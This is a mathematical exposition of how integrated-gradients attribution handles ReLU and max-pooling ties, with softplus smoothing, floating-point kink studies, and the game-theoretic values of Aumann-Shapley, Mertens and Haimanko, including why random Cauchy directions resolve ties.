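A softplus network has a gradient everywhere, so it needs no convention. Its shares converge to those of the ReLU network, but the theorem that proves this excludes ties. At a tie, the limit again depends on how the programmer wrote the network.

The slope of the softplus function s_α(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−αz)), which is 1/2 at z = 0 for every α. Replacing the ReLU in ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ therefore gives the gradient (1/2, −1/2) + (0, 1) = (1/2, 1/2) along the diagonal, and the shares are (1/2, 1/2) however sharp the corner is. The mirrored form gives the same shares, because the two programs now compute the same smooth function:

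s_α(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = ln(exp(αx₁) + exp(αx₂))/α = s_α(x₂ − x₁) + x₁.

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) + x₂ is still the maximum. As in the earlier example of nested softplus units, the inner slope is 1/2, and the outer slope is 1/(1 + exp(−ln 2)) = 2/3 because the outer unit receives ln(2)/α instead of 0. The nested pair has slope 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the gradient is (1/3, −1/3) + (0, 1) = (1/3, 2/3), and the shares are (1/3, 2/3) for every α. Increasing α shrinks the inner unit's output but sharpens the outer unit's corner at the same rate, so the two effects cancel.

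The nested version equals ln(exp(αx₁) + 2 exp(αx₂))/α, which is a smoothed maximum of x₁ and two copies of x₂. At a tie, all three have equal shares, so x₂'s total share is 2/3. Each further ReLU adds another copy of x₂, so with k nested ReLUs, x₁'s share is 1/(k + 1). With ten, it is 1/11.

Nesting is an artificial way to write a maximum, but the size of the weights has a similar effect. A ReLU network computes the same function if we multiply a unit's incoming weights by a positive number c and divide its outgoing weights by c. For example, ReLU(c · ReLU(z))/c equals ReLU(z). In the softplus version, the outer slope at the tie becomes 2ᶜ/(1 + 2ᶜ), and x₁'s share is half of that. This share is 1/3 for c = 1 and 4/9 for c = 3, and it can take any value between 1/4 and 1/2. Two trained networks that compute the same function can therefore give different shares after smoothing.

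Softplus does split the three-way maximum max(max(x₁, x₂), x₃) evenly at a tie if both steps use the plain form. The inner maximum then exceeds x₃ by ln(2)/α, so the outer slope is again 2/3. The inputs x₁ and x₂ get 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 each, and x₃ gets the remaining 1/3. The same factor of 2/3 distorts the nested form, but here it corrects the (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) that repeated even splitting gives.

Near a tie, smoothing replaces the jump in the shares with a gradual change whose width depends on α. At the input (1, 1.01), x₂ is larger along the whole path, so integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 0. The plain softplus form gives x₁ about 0.38 for α = 100 and 0.07 for α = 1,000.

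*Feature Attribution from First Principles* smooths the output of the whole network with a local weighted average. This avoids the dependence on code, because the average uses only the function's values. The split at a tie then depends on the shape of the averaging weights.

### How often computation lands on a kink

With exact real numbers, a unit with random weights would almost never receive an input of exactly zero. Floating-point arithmetic makes this more likely because it stores each number to a limited number of digits. For example, the integral for ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) can be approximated with gradients at t = 1/300, 2/300, …, 1. The kink is at t = 1/3, which neither 32-bit nor 64-bit arithmetic can represent exactly. But x₁ + 2x₂ rounds to exactly 1 at that step in both formats, so the unit's input is zero. The effect on the attribution is small,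 since x₁'s share is 200/300 with slope 0 at the kink and 201/300 with slope 1.

Bertoin and colleagues measured how often such coincidences matter. They drew 1,000 sets of random weights for a fully connected network on MNIST. For each set, they ran backpropagation, the usual form of automatic differentiation, once with a ReLU slope of 0 at zero and once with a slope of 1. With 16-bit numbers, the two results differed somewhere in the data for every set of weights. With 32-bit numbers they differed for 40 per cent of the sets, and with 64-bit numbers for none. In the 32-bit runs, the choice of slope affected far fewer than 1 per cent of the mini-batches, the small groups of images processed together during training.

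Ties in max pooling are more common. Boustany compared first-entry pooling with even splitting in VGG11, an image network with 11 layers, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR10. Boustany again drew 1,000 sets of random weights, and counted only differences above a threshold meant to screen out rounding noise:

| | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets of weights with a difference | 100% | 100% | 0% |
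| Mini-batches with a difference | 100% | 46.67% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues give a theoretical bound on the fraction of parameter settings that put at least one ReLU exactly on its kink, assuming that the computation has no rounding errors. Suppose each unit has its own bias, a constant added to its weighted sum. If we fix all the other parameters, at most one value of the bias puts the unit on its kink. With n ReLUs and M representable numbers, the fraction is therefore at most n/M. For a million ReLUs and about 2³² representable numbers, this is 0.023 per cent. The bound grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so for 300 points on an attribution path it is about 7 per cent. With 16-bit numbers, M is at most 65,536, so the bound for a million ReLUs exceeds 100 per cent and is uninformative.

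### From training to attribution paths

These studies mainly concern training, which needs the gradient with respect to the weights, and the choice of slope seems to matter little there. Boustany found no effect on test accuracy for realistic ways of splitting ties in max pooling. Boustany also reports that Bertoin and colleagues published an erratum in 2023 saying the effect on training for ReLU was smaller than they had first described.

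An isolated tie also matters little for attribution, since it changes only one gradient in the sum. Such ties often occur at the baseline. Suppose a pooling window has final pixel values 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the baseline is black. At t = 0 all four pixels tie at zero, so first-entry pooling selects the pixel that ends at 1, although the pixel that ends at 4 is the largest everywhere else on the path. A sum of 50 steps that includes t = 0 but not t = 1 gives (1 + 49 × 4)/50 = 3.94 instead of 4. Evaluating the gradient at the midpoint of each step avoids this error.

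Ties between identical patches, by contrast, persist along the path, and greater precision does not remove them. Experiments on weight gradients can miss them. In the two-patch image, the gradient of the filter's response with respect to a weight is the brightness of the corresponding pixel, which is the same in both patches. The weight gradient therefore stays the same whichever patch the software selects, while the pixel gradient moves from one patch to the other. Boustany's small experiments include such a case, with four equal pixels of 1.4 and one common weight. The weight gradients under first-entry and even splitting differ by only about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is rounding error, but the pixel gradients are proportional to (1, 0, 0, 0) under first-entry splitting and (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) under even splitting. Finding no differences in weight gradients at 64 bits is therefore no evidence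 that attributions are free of ties.

The reassuring theorems about weights do not carry over to inputs either. Lee and colleagues prove that if every unit has its own bias, automatic differentiation gives the true gradient with respect to the parameters wherever one exists. At a kink it gives a member of the Clarke subdifferential, provided that the library's slope for each unit is a limit of nearby slopes. Their theorems leave out max pooling. The program for x₁ above shows what goes wrong with inputs. Give its two ReLUs biases b₁ and b₂:

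ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + b₁) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁ + b₂) + x₂.

This function has a kink in the biases at b₁ = b₂ = 0, so the parameter gradient does not exist there and the theorem requires only a Clarke candidate. As a function of the inputs, it equals x₁ and has no kink. The software returns the gradient (0, 1), which is the correct input gradient for slightly different networks whose biases are both just below zero, so that both ReLUs are off near the diagonal.

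Park, Park and Hwang (2026), in *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, study gradients with respect to inputs and find that rounding can break implementation invariance even without kinks. For example, computing ABx as A(Bx) or as (AB)x can give different gradients because the intermediate results round differently. They also prove that a seven-layer network can produce almost any output values together with almost any input gradients computed by automatic differentiation. Their construction sums the outputs of two networks, one with the desired outputs and a computed gradient of zero, and the other with outputs of zero and the desired computed gradient. It works for ReLU and for smooth units such as GELU and the sigmoid.

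A network could therefore classify images correctly while its computed gradients, and so its integrated gradients, were zero for every image. A completeness check would detect the problem, because the shares would not add up to the change in output. Such a network is very unlike any that training produces, because it needs a separate component for every input the computer can represent.

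## How does the theory of games with a continuum of players handle kinks?

Game theorists encountered persistent ties in the 1970s, in models of markets with very many traders. They eventually handled them by stepping slightly off the path in a random direction, taking the gradient there, and averaging over the directions. The axiom that relabelling the players must only relabel their payoffs largely determines how to draw the direction.

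### Games in which no player matters alone

A cooperative game assigns a number v(S), called the worth, to every set S of players, called a coalition, with v(∅) = 0. The worth is what the coalition's members can earn together or what it costs to serve them. In a nonatomic game, the players form a continuum, like the points between 0 and 1, and no single player changes a coalition's worth by joining or leaving. Aumann and Shapley founded the theory of how to divide the worth among the players of such games in their 1974 book *Values of Non-Atomic Games*.

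In the simplest examples, the players fall into n disjoint groups, and the worth of a coalition depends only on the fraction sᵢ of each group in it: v(S) = f(s₁, …, sₙ). Cost sharing fits this pattern if every infinitesimal unit of demand is a player, group i consists of the units of good i, and f(s₁, …, sₙ) = F(s₁x₁, …, sₙxₙ). The total payoff of group i is then the cost share of good i. In general, nonatomic measures μ₁(S), …, μₙ(S) replace the fractions. These measures may overlap, so one player can count toward several of them.

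*Values of Games with Infinitely Many Players* (Neyman, 2001) defines a value on a class of games as a rule that divides the worth of the set of all players among them and satisfies the axioms of linearity, efficiency (that is, completeness), positivity and symmetry. Positivity means that no payoff is negative if adding members never lowers a coalition's worth. Symmetry means that relabelling the players relabels their payoffs in the same way.

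Symmetry is a stronger requirement with a continuum of players than with finitely many. A relabelling is any measurable one-to-one map of the continuum onto itself, and such a map can stretch a short interval over a long one, so the number of players in a group has no meaning. A relabelling can swap group 1 with group 2, or with groups 2 and 3 combined.

For a game f(μ(S)) that depends on a single measure μ, symmetry and efficiency determine the payoffs. Relabelling the players in a way that preserves μ does not change the game, so by symmetry it cannot change the payoffs. Only multiples of μ are unchanged by every such relabelling, and efficiency then requires the payoff of S to be f(1)μ(S). Aumann and Shapley proved that exactly one value exists on the class of games that can be approximated by sums of powers of such measures. This class contains every continuously differentiable function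 of several measures. It also contains functions of one measure that have kinks, provided that each is the integral of its slope.

### The diagonal formula

When finitely many players arrive one at a time in random order, each player's Shapley value is the average amount by which its arrival raises the worth of the group already present. Neyman's survey shows what happens as the players become numerous and individually small.

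Give every player an independent arrival time, uniform between 0 and 1. By time t each player has arrived with probability t. If group i has m equal players, the fraction of the group that has arrived has mean t and variance t(1 − t)/m. With 10,000 players, its standard deviation halfway through is 0.005. The players who have already arrived are thus a near-perfect sample of the whole population, with a fraction close to t of every group, and their worth is close to f(t, …, t). A newcomer from group i raises it by the newcomer's weight times ∂f/∂xᵢ at about this point. Since the newcomer's own arrival time is uniform, the payoff of group i tends to

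φᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(t, …, t) dt.

This is the diagonal formula. For the cost-sharing game it becomes xᵢ ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂xᵢ)(tx) dt, which is the integrated-gradients share with a zero baseline. The path is straight because a large random sample contains the same proportion of every group, so the derivation does not need to assume it.

Coalitions far from the diagonal become so improbable that their worth drops out. Neyman proved in 1977 that every continuous value behaves this way: if two games agree on all coalitions that are nearly perfect samples, they have the same value. (Continuity here means that games whose difference varies little have similar payoffs.)

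The sample is never quite perfect, though. This does no harm where f is smooth, because the slopes near the diagonal are close to the slopes on it. But if a kink runs along the diagonal, the slopes depend on which side of it the sample lands, and the difference between the two sides doesn't shrink with the sampling error.

### Gloves

The standard example is a market for gloves. Group 1 owns the left gloves and group 2 owns the right gloves. A pair sells for a fixed price and a single glove is worthless, so the worth of a coalition is min(s₁, s₂), scaled so that all the pairs together are worth 1. This function has its kink along the diagonal, where s₁ = s₂. If there are n kinds of glove and a set needs one of each, the worth is min(s₁, …, sₙ).

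In any single glove game, swapping two groups leaves the game unchanged, so by symmetry all n groups receive the same payoff, and by efficiency each receives 1/n. It is much less obvious that these payoffs belong to a value, which must also cover sums and differences of glove games, including games that divide the players into groups differently. The payoffs of such a combination must not depend on which glove games one writes it in terms of, and they must be non-negative whenever the combination never falls as coalitions grow. Tauman (1981), in *Value on a class of non-differentiable market games*, proved that for each n, exactly one value exists on the space generated by the n-handed glove games with disjoint owners, and that it extends to the smallest space that also contains the smooth class of Aumann and Shapley.

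For some other kinked games, but not all, we can get the answer as a limit of Shapley values by splitting the continuum into ever smaller blocks and treating each block as one player. According to Neyman's survey, a game has an asymptotic value if every such sequence of partitions leads to the same limit. The minimum of two measures has an asymptotic value, but Aumann and Shapley showed that the minimum of three linearly independent measures does not.

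The sampling errors explain the difference. In a three-handed glove game, a newcomer adds something only if its kind of glove is the scarcest among those who have arrived. Split group i into mᵢ equal blocks. At time t, the fraction of group i present is roughly t plus a normally distributed error with variance t(1 − t)/mᵢ. The share of group 1 is therefore the probability that the first of three independent normal variables is the smallest, where the variances are proportional to 1/m₁, 1/m₂ and 1/m₃. This probability is

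1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), with ρ = σ₁² / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)(σ₁² + σ₃²)),

where σᵢ² is the variance for group i.

| Blocks in groups 1, 2 and 3, as a ratio | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 : 100 : 100 | 0.478 | 0.261 | 0.261 |
| 100 : 1 : 1 | 0.252 | 0.374 | 0.374 |

A coarsely divided group fluctuates more, so it is more often the scarcest. The ratio can stay fixed while all the blocks shrink, so every row is a valid limit. With only two groups, the ratio doesn't matter, because the difference between two independent symmetric errors is negative half the time, whatever their variances.

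Sergiu Hart built this dependence into the definition of measure-based values in 1980. These values start from a given population measure, which specifies how many players each group has, and require symmetry only under relabellings that preserve that measure. The errors are then normal, and the population measure determines their variances. This is reasonable for an economy in which people are the natural unit, but it does not give a value in the full sense, because the payoffs depend on information that the game v does not contain.

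### Mertens's construction

Mertens (1983), in *The Shapley Value in the Non Differentiable Case*, a technical report published as an article in 1988, found a way to keep full symmetry. The first of the construction's three steps extends the game to ideal coalitions, to which each player may belong partially. For a function f of finitely many nonatomic measures, this only means evaluating f at arbitrary fractions.

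The first is a two-sided derivative along the diagonal. For a direction y = (y₁, …, yₙ), define

f̄(y) = the limit, as ε falls to 0, of (1/2ε) ∫₀¹ [f(t + εy₁, …, t + εyₙ) − f(t − εy₁, …, t − εyₙ)] dt.

Near the ends of the diagonal, some of these points fall outside the range of possible fractions, and the full definition includes a convention for them that does not affect the limit. If f is smooth, f̄(y) is linear in y and its coefficients are the payoffs from the diagonal formula. For a glove game, moving forwards changes the minimum by ε times the smallest yᵢ, and moving backwards lowers it by ε times the largest, so f̄(y) = (min yᵢ + max yᵢ)/2.

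With two groups this is (y₁ + y₂)/2, which is linear, so each group gets 1/2 and the two-handed game needs no further step. With three groups, setting y = (1, 0, 0) gives group 1 (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The other two groups would also get 1/2 each, so the payoffs would add up to 3/2 although the game is worth 1. Mertens's earlier extension of the diagonal formula stopped at this step, which is why it left out glove markets with more than two kinds of glove.

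The second step handles the remaining kink by taking the gradient of f̄ at a random direction X = (X₁, …, Xₙ) and averaging over X. For three gloves, the gradient of (min + max)/2 gives 1/2 to the group with the smallest Xᵢ and 1/2 to the group with the largest. If the Xᵢ are independent with the same continuous distribution, each group has probability 1/3 of being smallest and the same probability of being largest, so each receives 1/3.

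For continuous piecewise-linear functions and disjoint groups, the whole procedure comes down to a single formula:

φᵢ = ∫₀¹ E[the slope of f in xᵢ just off (t, …, t) in the direction X] dt.

The earlier rules, which showed that the path-method axioms don't determine how to handle ties, also used the gradient slightly to one side of the path. Mertens's value averages such rules over a random choice of side.

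For example, suppose a product needs three parts. Group 1 owns all of part A and half of part C, group 2 owns all of part B, and group 3 owns the other half of part C. The worth is

min(s₁, s₂, (s₁ + s₃)/2).

All three terms equal t along the diagonal. Just off it, the scarcest part determines the gradient:

- Part A is the scarcest if X₁ is below both X₂ and X₃, which has probability 1/3.
- Part C is the scarcest if X₃ < X₁ and (X₁ + X₃)/2 < X₂. Exchanging X₁ and X₃ leaves their average the same, so the probability is half that of (X₁ + X₃)/2 < X₂, or 1/4 if the distribution is symmetric around zero.
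- Part B is the scarcest in the remaining cases, with probability 5/12.

Group 1 receives 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 11/24, group 2 receives 10/24 and group 3 receives 3/24.

### Why the directions follow a Cauchy distribution

These examples would have the same results for any independent, identically distributed Xᵢ that are continuous and symmetric around zero. The results for other games depend on the distribution, and the normal distribution contradicts the symmetry axiom, even though it seems the obvious choice.

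In a three-handed glove game where two groups of equal weight, 3 and 4, both own the third kind of glove, the worth is min(s₁, s₂, (s₃ + s₄)/2). We can treat groups 3 and 4 as a single group because they own the same kind of glove. The game is then the ordinary three-handed game, so groups 3 and 4 together must receive 1/3.

If each of the four groups now has an independent standard normal Xᵢ, the third glove is the scarcest when (X₃ + X₄)/2 is below both X₁ and X₂. This average has variance 1/2, so it is the smallest of the three less often than X₁ or X₂. The formula for three normal variables gives it a probability of 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or about 0.304, of being the smallest. The payoffs would therefore depend on whether we regard the third glove's owners as one group or two.

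To avoid this, the average of two independent copies of X must have the same distribution as X itself. Mertens's proof builds the requirement up in general:

1. Take an infinite sequence of disjoint groups. Some relabelling carries out any exchange among them, so the joint distribution of X₁, X₂, … must not change when we permute the variables. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence consists of independent draws from one distribution, which may itself be random.
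2. Merge the first n groups with equal weights. Some relabelling turns group 1 into the merged group and leaves the later groups in place. The merged group's displacement is (X₁ + … + Xₙ)/n, so this average must have the same distribution as X₁, for every n.

The standard Cauchy distribution, whose density is 1/(π(1 + x²)), has this property. The quickest proof uses the characteristic function E[exp(isX)], which determines a distribution completely. For the standard Cauchy distribution it is exp(−|s|), as we can check by transforming back:

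(1/2π) ∫ exp(−|s|) exp(−isx) ds = (1/2π) [1/(1 + ix) + 1/(1 − ix)] = 1/(π(1 + x²)).

The characteristic function of a sum of independent variables is the product of theirs. Dividing a variable by n replaces s with s/n. The average of n independent standard Cauchy variables therefore has the characteristic function

[exp(−|s|/n)]ⁿ = exp(−|s|),

so it is again standard Cauchy. Unequal weights w₁, …, wₙ that are non-negative and add up to 1 work too, because the product of the factors exp(−wᵢ|s|) is also exp(−|s|). For normal variables the same calculation turns exp(−s²/2) into exp(−s²/(2n)), which belongs to a narrower distribution. Cauchy variables take extreme values so often that they have no mean, and averaging them does not narrow the spread.

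Up to scale, the Cauchy distribution is the only distribution symmetric around zero that is unchanged by averaging independent draws. Let φ(s) be the characteristic function of any such distribution, so that φ(s) = φ(s/n)ⁿ for every n. Because φ is real and continuous with φ(0) = 1, φ(s/n) is positive for large n, so φ(s) is positive everywhere. Let g(s) = −ln φ(s). Then g(s) = n·g(s/n), so g(qs) = q·g(s) for every positive rational q. By continuity g(s) = c·s for positive s, and by symmetry g(s) = c|s| for all s. This is a Cauchy distribution with scale c, or no displacement at all if c = 0.

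Without the assumption of symmetry around zero, the only new possibility is a shift that is the same for every group. This shift moves the point along the diagonal, which does not change the gradient of f̄. The scale does not matter either, because f̄ has the same gradient all along a ray. Every permissible distribution with a positive scale therefore gives the same value, as does any random mixture of them.

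*Nondifferentiable TU markets* (Mertens, 1988), a companion chapter, compares the use of symmetry in smooth and kinked games to two theorems about averages. Smooth games use symmetry only in a first-order sense, like the law of large numbers, by which the sample lies near the diagonal. Kinked games use it in a second-order sense, like the central limit theorem, which describes the errors around the mean, although the errors in these games are not normal.

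When the measures overlap, one can often split the players into disjoint groups and give each group its own Cauchy variable, as in the example with three parts. Mertens's general definition avoids this split by specifying the joint distribution of the displacements of μ₁, …, μₙ through its characteristic function, exp(−‖s₁μ₁ + … + sₙμₙ‖), where ‖·‖ is the total size of the combined measure, counting negative parts as positive. When the measures are on disjoint groups, this size is |s₁| + … + |sₙ|, so the displacements are independent standard Cauchy variables.

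### The core of a market

A market game describes what coalitions of traders can achieve by exchanging their goods. Its function f is concave and doubles when all the traders' resources double. The core is the set of divisions under which no coalition receives less than it could earn alone. If f is smooth, the core contains only one division, which is the value. In the two-handed glove game, where f has a kink, the core contains every split between left and right owners, from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

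When f is a function of disjoint groups, the core consists of the Clarke candidates for the gradient on the diagonal. Each random direction selects one corner of this set, and Mertens's value is the average of the selected corners, so it always lies in the core. For three gloves the core is a triangle, and each corner has weight 1/3. According to a theorem of Hart's in Neyman's survey, a glove game has an asymptotic value, which is a limit from finite games, exactly when its core has a centre of symmetry. The limit therefore exists for two gloves, whose core is a line segment, but not for three, because a triangle has no centre of symmetry.

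### Which games the value covers

Mertens's value exists for every game built from finitely many measures using finitely many sums, products, maxima and minima. It also exists for market games that are functions of finitely many measures, games with finitely many players, and some voting games in which the worth jumps. According to Neyman's survey, when the groups are disjoint, the value also exists for every continuous piecewise-linear f with f(0) = 0. A pure ReLU network is such a function once we measure its inputs and output relative to their baseline values.

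Some continuous functions are still too irregular. The survey gives the example

f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁ − x₂) sin(ln|x₁ − x₂|), with f = 0 on the diagonal.

This function is Lipschitz, but its slopes oscillate faster and faster toward the diagonal. For y = (1, 0), the two-sided difference at distance ε is sin(ln ε), which has no limit, so f̄ does not exist.

*Values of non-atomic vector measure games* (Neyman, 2001) constructs a value that covers this case too. It exists for every function of finitely many nonatomic probability measures that is continuous at both ends of the diagonal and has bounded variation, meaning that it is the difference of two games whose worth never falls as coalitions grow. Instead of a derivative, the construction uses the gain from a small but finite step. For a small δ, it moves off the diagonal by δ²X, with X drawn from the same distribution as in Mertens's value, and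 then adds a fraction δ³ of the coalition S whose payoff it is computing. The gain from adding this fraction, divided by δ³ and averaged over t and X, approximates the payoff of S. Because δ³ is much smaller than δ², the step from the displaced point rarely crosses the kink.

For fixed δ this rule violates all the axioms slightly, and the violations vanish as δ goes to zero. If the payoffs have no ordinary limit, the construction uses a Banach limit, a generalised limit that assigns a number to every bounded function of δ in a linear and order-preserving way. The result can depend on which Banach limit is chosen. In the oscillating example, the slope in x₁ is sin(ln|x₁ − x₂|) + cos(ln|x₁ − x₂|). Averaging it over Cauchy directions multiplies the size of the oscillation by 1/cosh(π/2), or about 0.40, but the payoff of group 1 still oscillates between about −0.56 and 0.56 as δ shrinks. Different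 Banach limits can give any number in this range. Group 2's payoff is the negative of group 1's, since f(1, 1) = 0.

Neyman asked whether the two values agree apart from this choice. Edhan (2013), in *Values of nondifferentiable vector measure games*, proved that they are equal on every game that both constructions cover and for which the ordinary limit exists. The two constructions therefore give the same answer for piecewise-linear functions.

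### Uniqueness

Mertens showed that only one kind of random displacement yields a value, but this leaves open whether a different kind of rule might satisfy the same axioms. The strongest results on this question concern particular classes of games.

Neyman's survey reports two uniqueness theorems by Haimanko for functions of disjoint groups. Mertens's value is the only value on the space generated by continuous piecewise-linear functions, and the only value on a space generated by certain concave Lipschitz functions. The piecewise-linear theorem is the counterpart of Haimanko's cost-sharing theorem.

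*Payoffs in Nondifferentiable Perfectly Competitive TU Economies* (Haimanko, 2002) shows that, in markets with finitely many types of trader, only Mertens's value satisfies four axioms. The first two are efficiency and symmetry. The third requires a trader's payoff in an economy with two separate parts to be the sum of the trader's payoffs in each part, and the fourth requires payoffs in two games to differ by no more than the games do. Together, the axioms imply that the payoffs lie in the core and that two markets with the same core have the same payoffs, even though none of the axioms refers to the core.

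The proof resembles Samet and Tauman's proof for smooth costs, but uses directions instead of points on the path. The axioms imply positivity, so by the Riesz representation theorem a group's payoff is an average of its slope over some unknown probability distribution, at least for functions whose slopes vary continuously off the diagonal. A game that is zero near the diagonal has zero payoffs, so the distribution must assign all its probability to directions infinitesimally close to the diagonal. To identify the distribution, Haimanko splits one group into two parts with weights α and 1 − α. The payoffs must not depend on the split, so the displacement of the original group must have the same distribution as the weighted average of the displacements of its parts, which again leads to the Cauchy distribution.

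This argument relies on the groups being disjoint. *Values of vector measure market games and their representations* (Edhan, 2016) removes that restriction and proves that Mertens's value is the only continuous value on market games that are functions of finitely many measures. If the functions are also Lipschitz, the four standard axioms are enough to prove uniqueness without assuming continuity. Edhan describes dropping disjointness as a milestone toward settling uniqueness on the space of all market games, which was still an open question.

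## Which rule do the axioms single out for piecewise-linear costs?

For piecewise-linear costs, only one rule satisfies the axioms behind the Aumann-Shapley theorem. It works even when the path runs along a kink, where it averages the slopes a small step off the path in random directions, as Mertens's value does. Haimanko proved this for cost functions in 2001. A change of coordinates extends the result to every network made of linear layers, ReLUs and max pooling.

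### Haimanko's theorem

The Aumann-Shapley formula already handles kinks that the path only crosses. Samet and colleagues give an example with two depots that hold 20 units each and two destinations that need 20 units each. Shipping a unit from the first depot costs 10 to destination 1 and 15 to destination 2. From the second depot, the costs are 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan costs 20,300 and supplies destination 1 entirely from the second depot. Billing each destination for its own shipments would charge destination 1 20,000 and destination 2 only 300, although destination 1 is cheaper to serve from either depot.

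Along the straight path, the marginal costs are (10, 15) until the cheap depot runs out at t = 1/2, and (1,000, 1,005) afterwards. The Aumann-Shapley prices are the averages, 505 and 510.

Samet and colleagues prove uniqueness for costs whose kinks lie in planes λ₁x₁ + … + λₙxₙ = α where no λᵢ is negative. The left side rises steadily along the path, so the path crosses each plane at most once. The kink of max(x₁, x₂) lies in the plane x₁ − x₂ = 0, which has a negative coefficient, so their theorem does not cover this function.

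Haimanko's theorem does. It concerns prices pᵢ(F, x), with a positive demand for every good, and it has five axioms. Cost sharing, additivity and rescaling invariance are the same as in the Aumann-Shapley theorem. The other two are:

- **Consistency**, in a version that also covers merging only some of the goods. If F(x₁, x₂, x₃) = G(x₁, x₂ + x₃), then goods 2 and 3 both have the price of the merged good, and good 1 has the same price under F and G. The same holds for any grouping of any number of goods.

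- **Monotonicity.** If F − G never falls as demands rise, then pᵢ(F, x) ≥ pᵢ(G, x) for every i.

Monotonicity replaces positivity, which is the special case of monotonicity where G = 0. Monotonicity is stronger when F and G belong to the class of cost functions but F − G does not, as can happen with convex functions.

The theorem covers two classes of cost function, both with F(0) = 0. The first contains convex Lipschitz functions with non-decreasing marginal costs to scale, meaning that scaling up the whole order never lowers the marginal cost of any good. The second contains non-decreasing, continuous piecewise-linear functions with finitely many pieces.

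The function max(x₁, x₂) belongs to both classes. The function max(x₁, 3x₂ − 1) is convex but belongs only to the second. Its slope in x₁ is 1 at demands (1, 0.5) but 0 at (3, 1.5), where the second term is larger.

On either class, exactly one price mechanism satisfies the five axioms. Haimanko calls it the Mertens mechanism. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent standard Cauchy variables. For piecewise-linear costs, the price of good i is

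pᵢ(F, x) = ∫₀¹ E[slope of F in xᵢ just off tx in the direction (x₁X₁, …, xₙXₙ)] dt.

For convex costs, "just off" is defined in two steps. The first is to find the rate at which F changes at tx in each direction y, which gives a function of y. The second is to take the slope of that function in yᵢ at y = (x₁X₁, …, xₙXₙ). This slope goes into the average.

Where F has a gradient, the direction doesn't matter and the formula reduces to the Aumann-Shapley price. At a tie, each direction selects one of the linear pieces that meet there. Each of these pieces gives the correct rate of change along the path, so cost sharing holds for each direction and therefore for the average. Additivity and monotonicity hold because the formula averages slopes. Rescaling invariance holds because each displacement is proportional to the demand.

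Consistency requires the Cauchy distribution. If the cost depends on goods 2 and 3 only through their sum, that sum shifts by x₂X₂ + x₃X₃. For Cauchy variables, this shift has the same distribution as (x₂ + x₃)X₂, the shift of the merged good.

### A tie among four inputs

Let F = max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2), with all four demands equal to 1. All three terms equal t along the path. The axioms determine the shares without any probability:

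1. For max(y₁, y₂, y₃) at (1, 1, 1), the three goods are interchangeable, so each has a price of 1/3.
2. Replace y₃ with the sum u + v, where u and v both equal 1/2. By consistency, u and v each have a price of 1/3 and therefore a share of 1/6.
3. Measure u and v in units half as large, so that u = x₃/2 and v = x₄/2. By rescaling invariance, the shares stay the same.

The shares are therefore (1/3, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6). The Mertens mechanism gives these values because (X₃ + X₄)/2 is also standard Cauchy, so each of the three terms is the largest with probability 1/3. When the third term is the largest, the slopes in x₃ and x₄ are both 1/2.

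With independent standard normal directions, the third term is the largest with a probability of only about 0.304, the same as in the glove game where two groups own the third kind of glove. The shares would be about (0.348, 0.348, 0.152, 0.152). They add up to 1 but violate consistency, because splitting the third good in two moves part of its cost to the other goods.

Further splitting moves more of the cost. If the third term is the average of k goods, its normal displacement has variance 1/k, and it is the largest with probability 1/4 + arcsin(1/(k + 1))/(2π).

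| Goods averaged in the third term | Their total share, normal directions | Their total share, Cauchy directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 0.304 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 0.264 | 0.333 |
| 100 | 0.252 | 0.333 |

The values in the normal column approach 1/4 as k grows, because the average stays close to 0 and so is the largest only when X₁ and X₂ are both negative.

### The proof: from axioms to a measure

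By rescaling invariance, we can take the demand for every good to be 1, so the path is the diagonal of the unit cube. Additivity extends the rule to differences of cost functions by p(F − G) = p(F) − p(G). If F − G = H − K, then F + K = H + G, and additivity gives p(F) − p(G) = p(H) − p(K), so the result does not depend on how the difference is written.

The main obstacle is that F may have no slope on the diagonal. Haimanko replaces each point on the cube's diagonal with a set of new points, one for each direction leading away from the diagonal. With three goods, this resembles drilling a thin hole along the diagonal. Each point on the wall of the hole represents a position t and a direction, and the slope there is the slope of F just off the diagonal in that direction. For max(x₁, x₂), the slope in x₁ is 1 on the side where x₁ > x₂ and 0 on the side where x₁ < x₂.

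Since F(0) = 0, the slopes determine F, so the price of good i is a linear function of the slopes. By monotonicity, the price is non-negative when all the slopes are.

The price of good i doesn't depend on the slopes in any other good j either. If the cost is xⱼ, its slope in xⱼ is 1 everywhere, and the price of good i is 0 by the dummy property, which follows from consistency and rescaling invariance. Any other slopes in xⱼ lie between two constants, so by positivity they also contribute 0 to the price of good i.

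For costs whose slopes are continuous on the enlarged cube, the Riesz representation theorem then gives the price of good i as the average of F's slope in xᵢ over some probability measure. Bounding a function above and below by continuous ones extends this result to costs whose slopes are discontinuous only on a set of measure zero. The remaining steps identify the measure.

### The proof: onto the diagonal

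The earlier theorems show that the axioms give the Aumann-Shapley prices on polynomials. Let N be a small neighbourhood of a point off the diagonal. For any ε > 0, some non-decreasing polynomial has a slope in xᵢ above 1/2 throughout N but below ε everywhere on the diagonal. Its price for good i is below ε, so the measure of N is below 2ε for every ε and must be zero. All of the measure must therefore lie on the wall of the hole.

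Polynomials are not piecewise linear, so the second class needs an extra argument. Samet and colleagues approximate the continuous slope of each power (n₁x₁ + … + nₘxₘ)ˡ with a step function, and so replace the power with a piecewise-linear function of the same weighted sum. Monotonicity guarantees that the prices converge, so a rule for piecewise-linear costs extends to polynomials and must agree with Aumann-Shapley on them.

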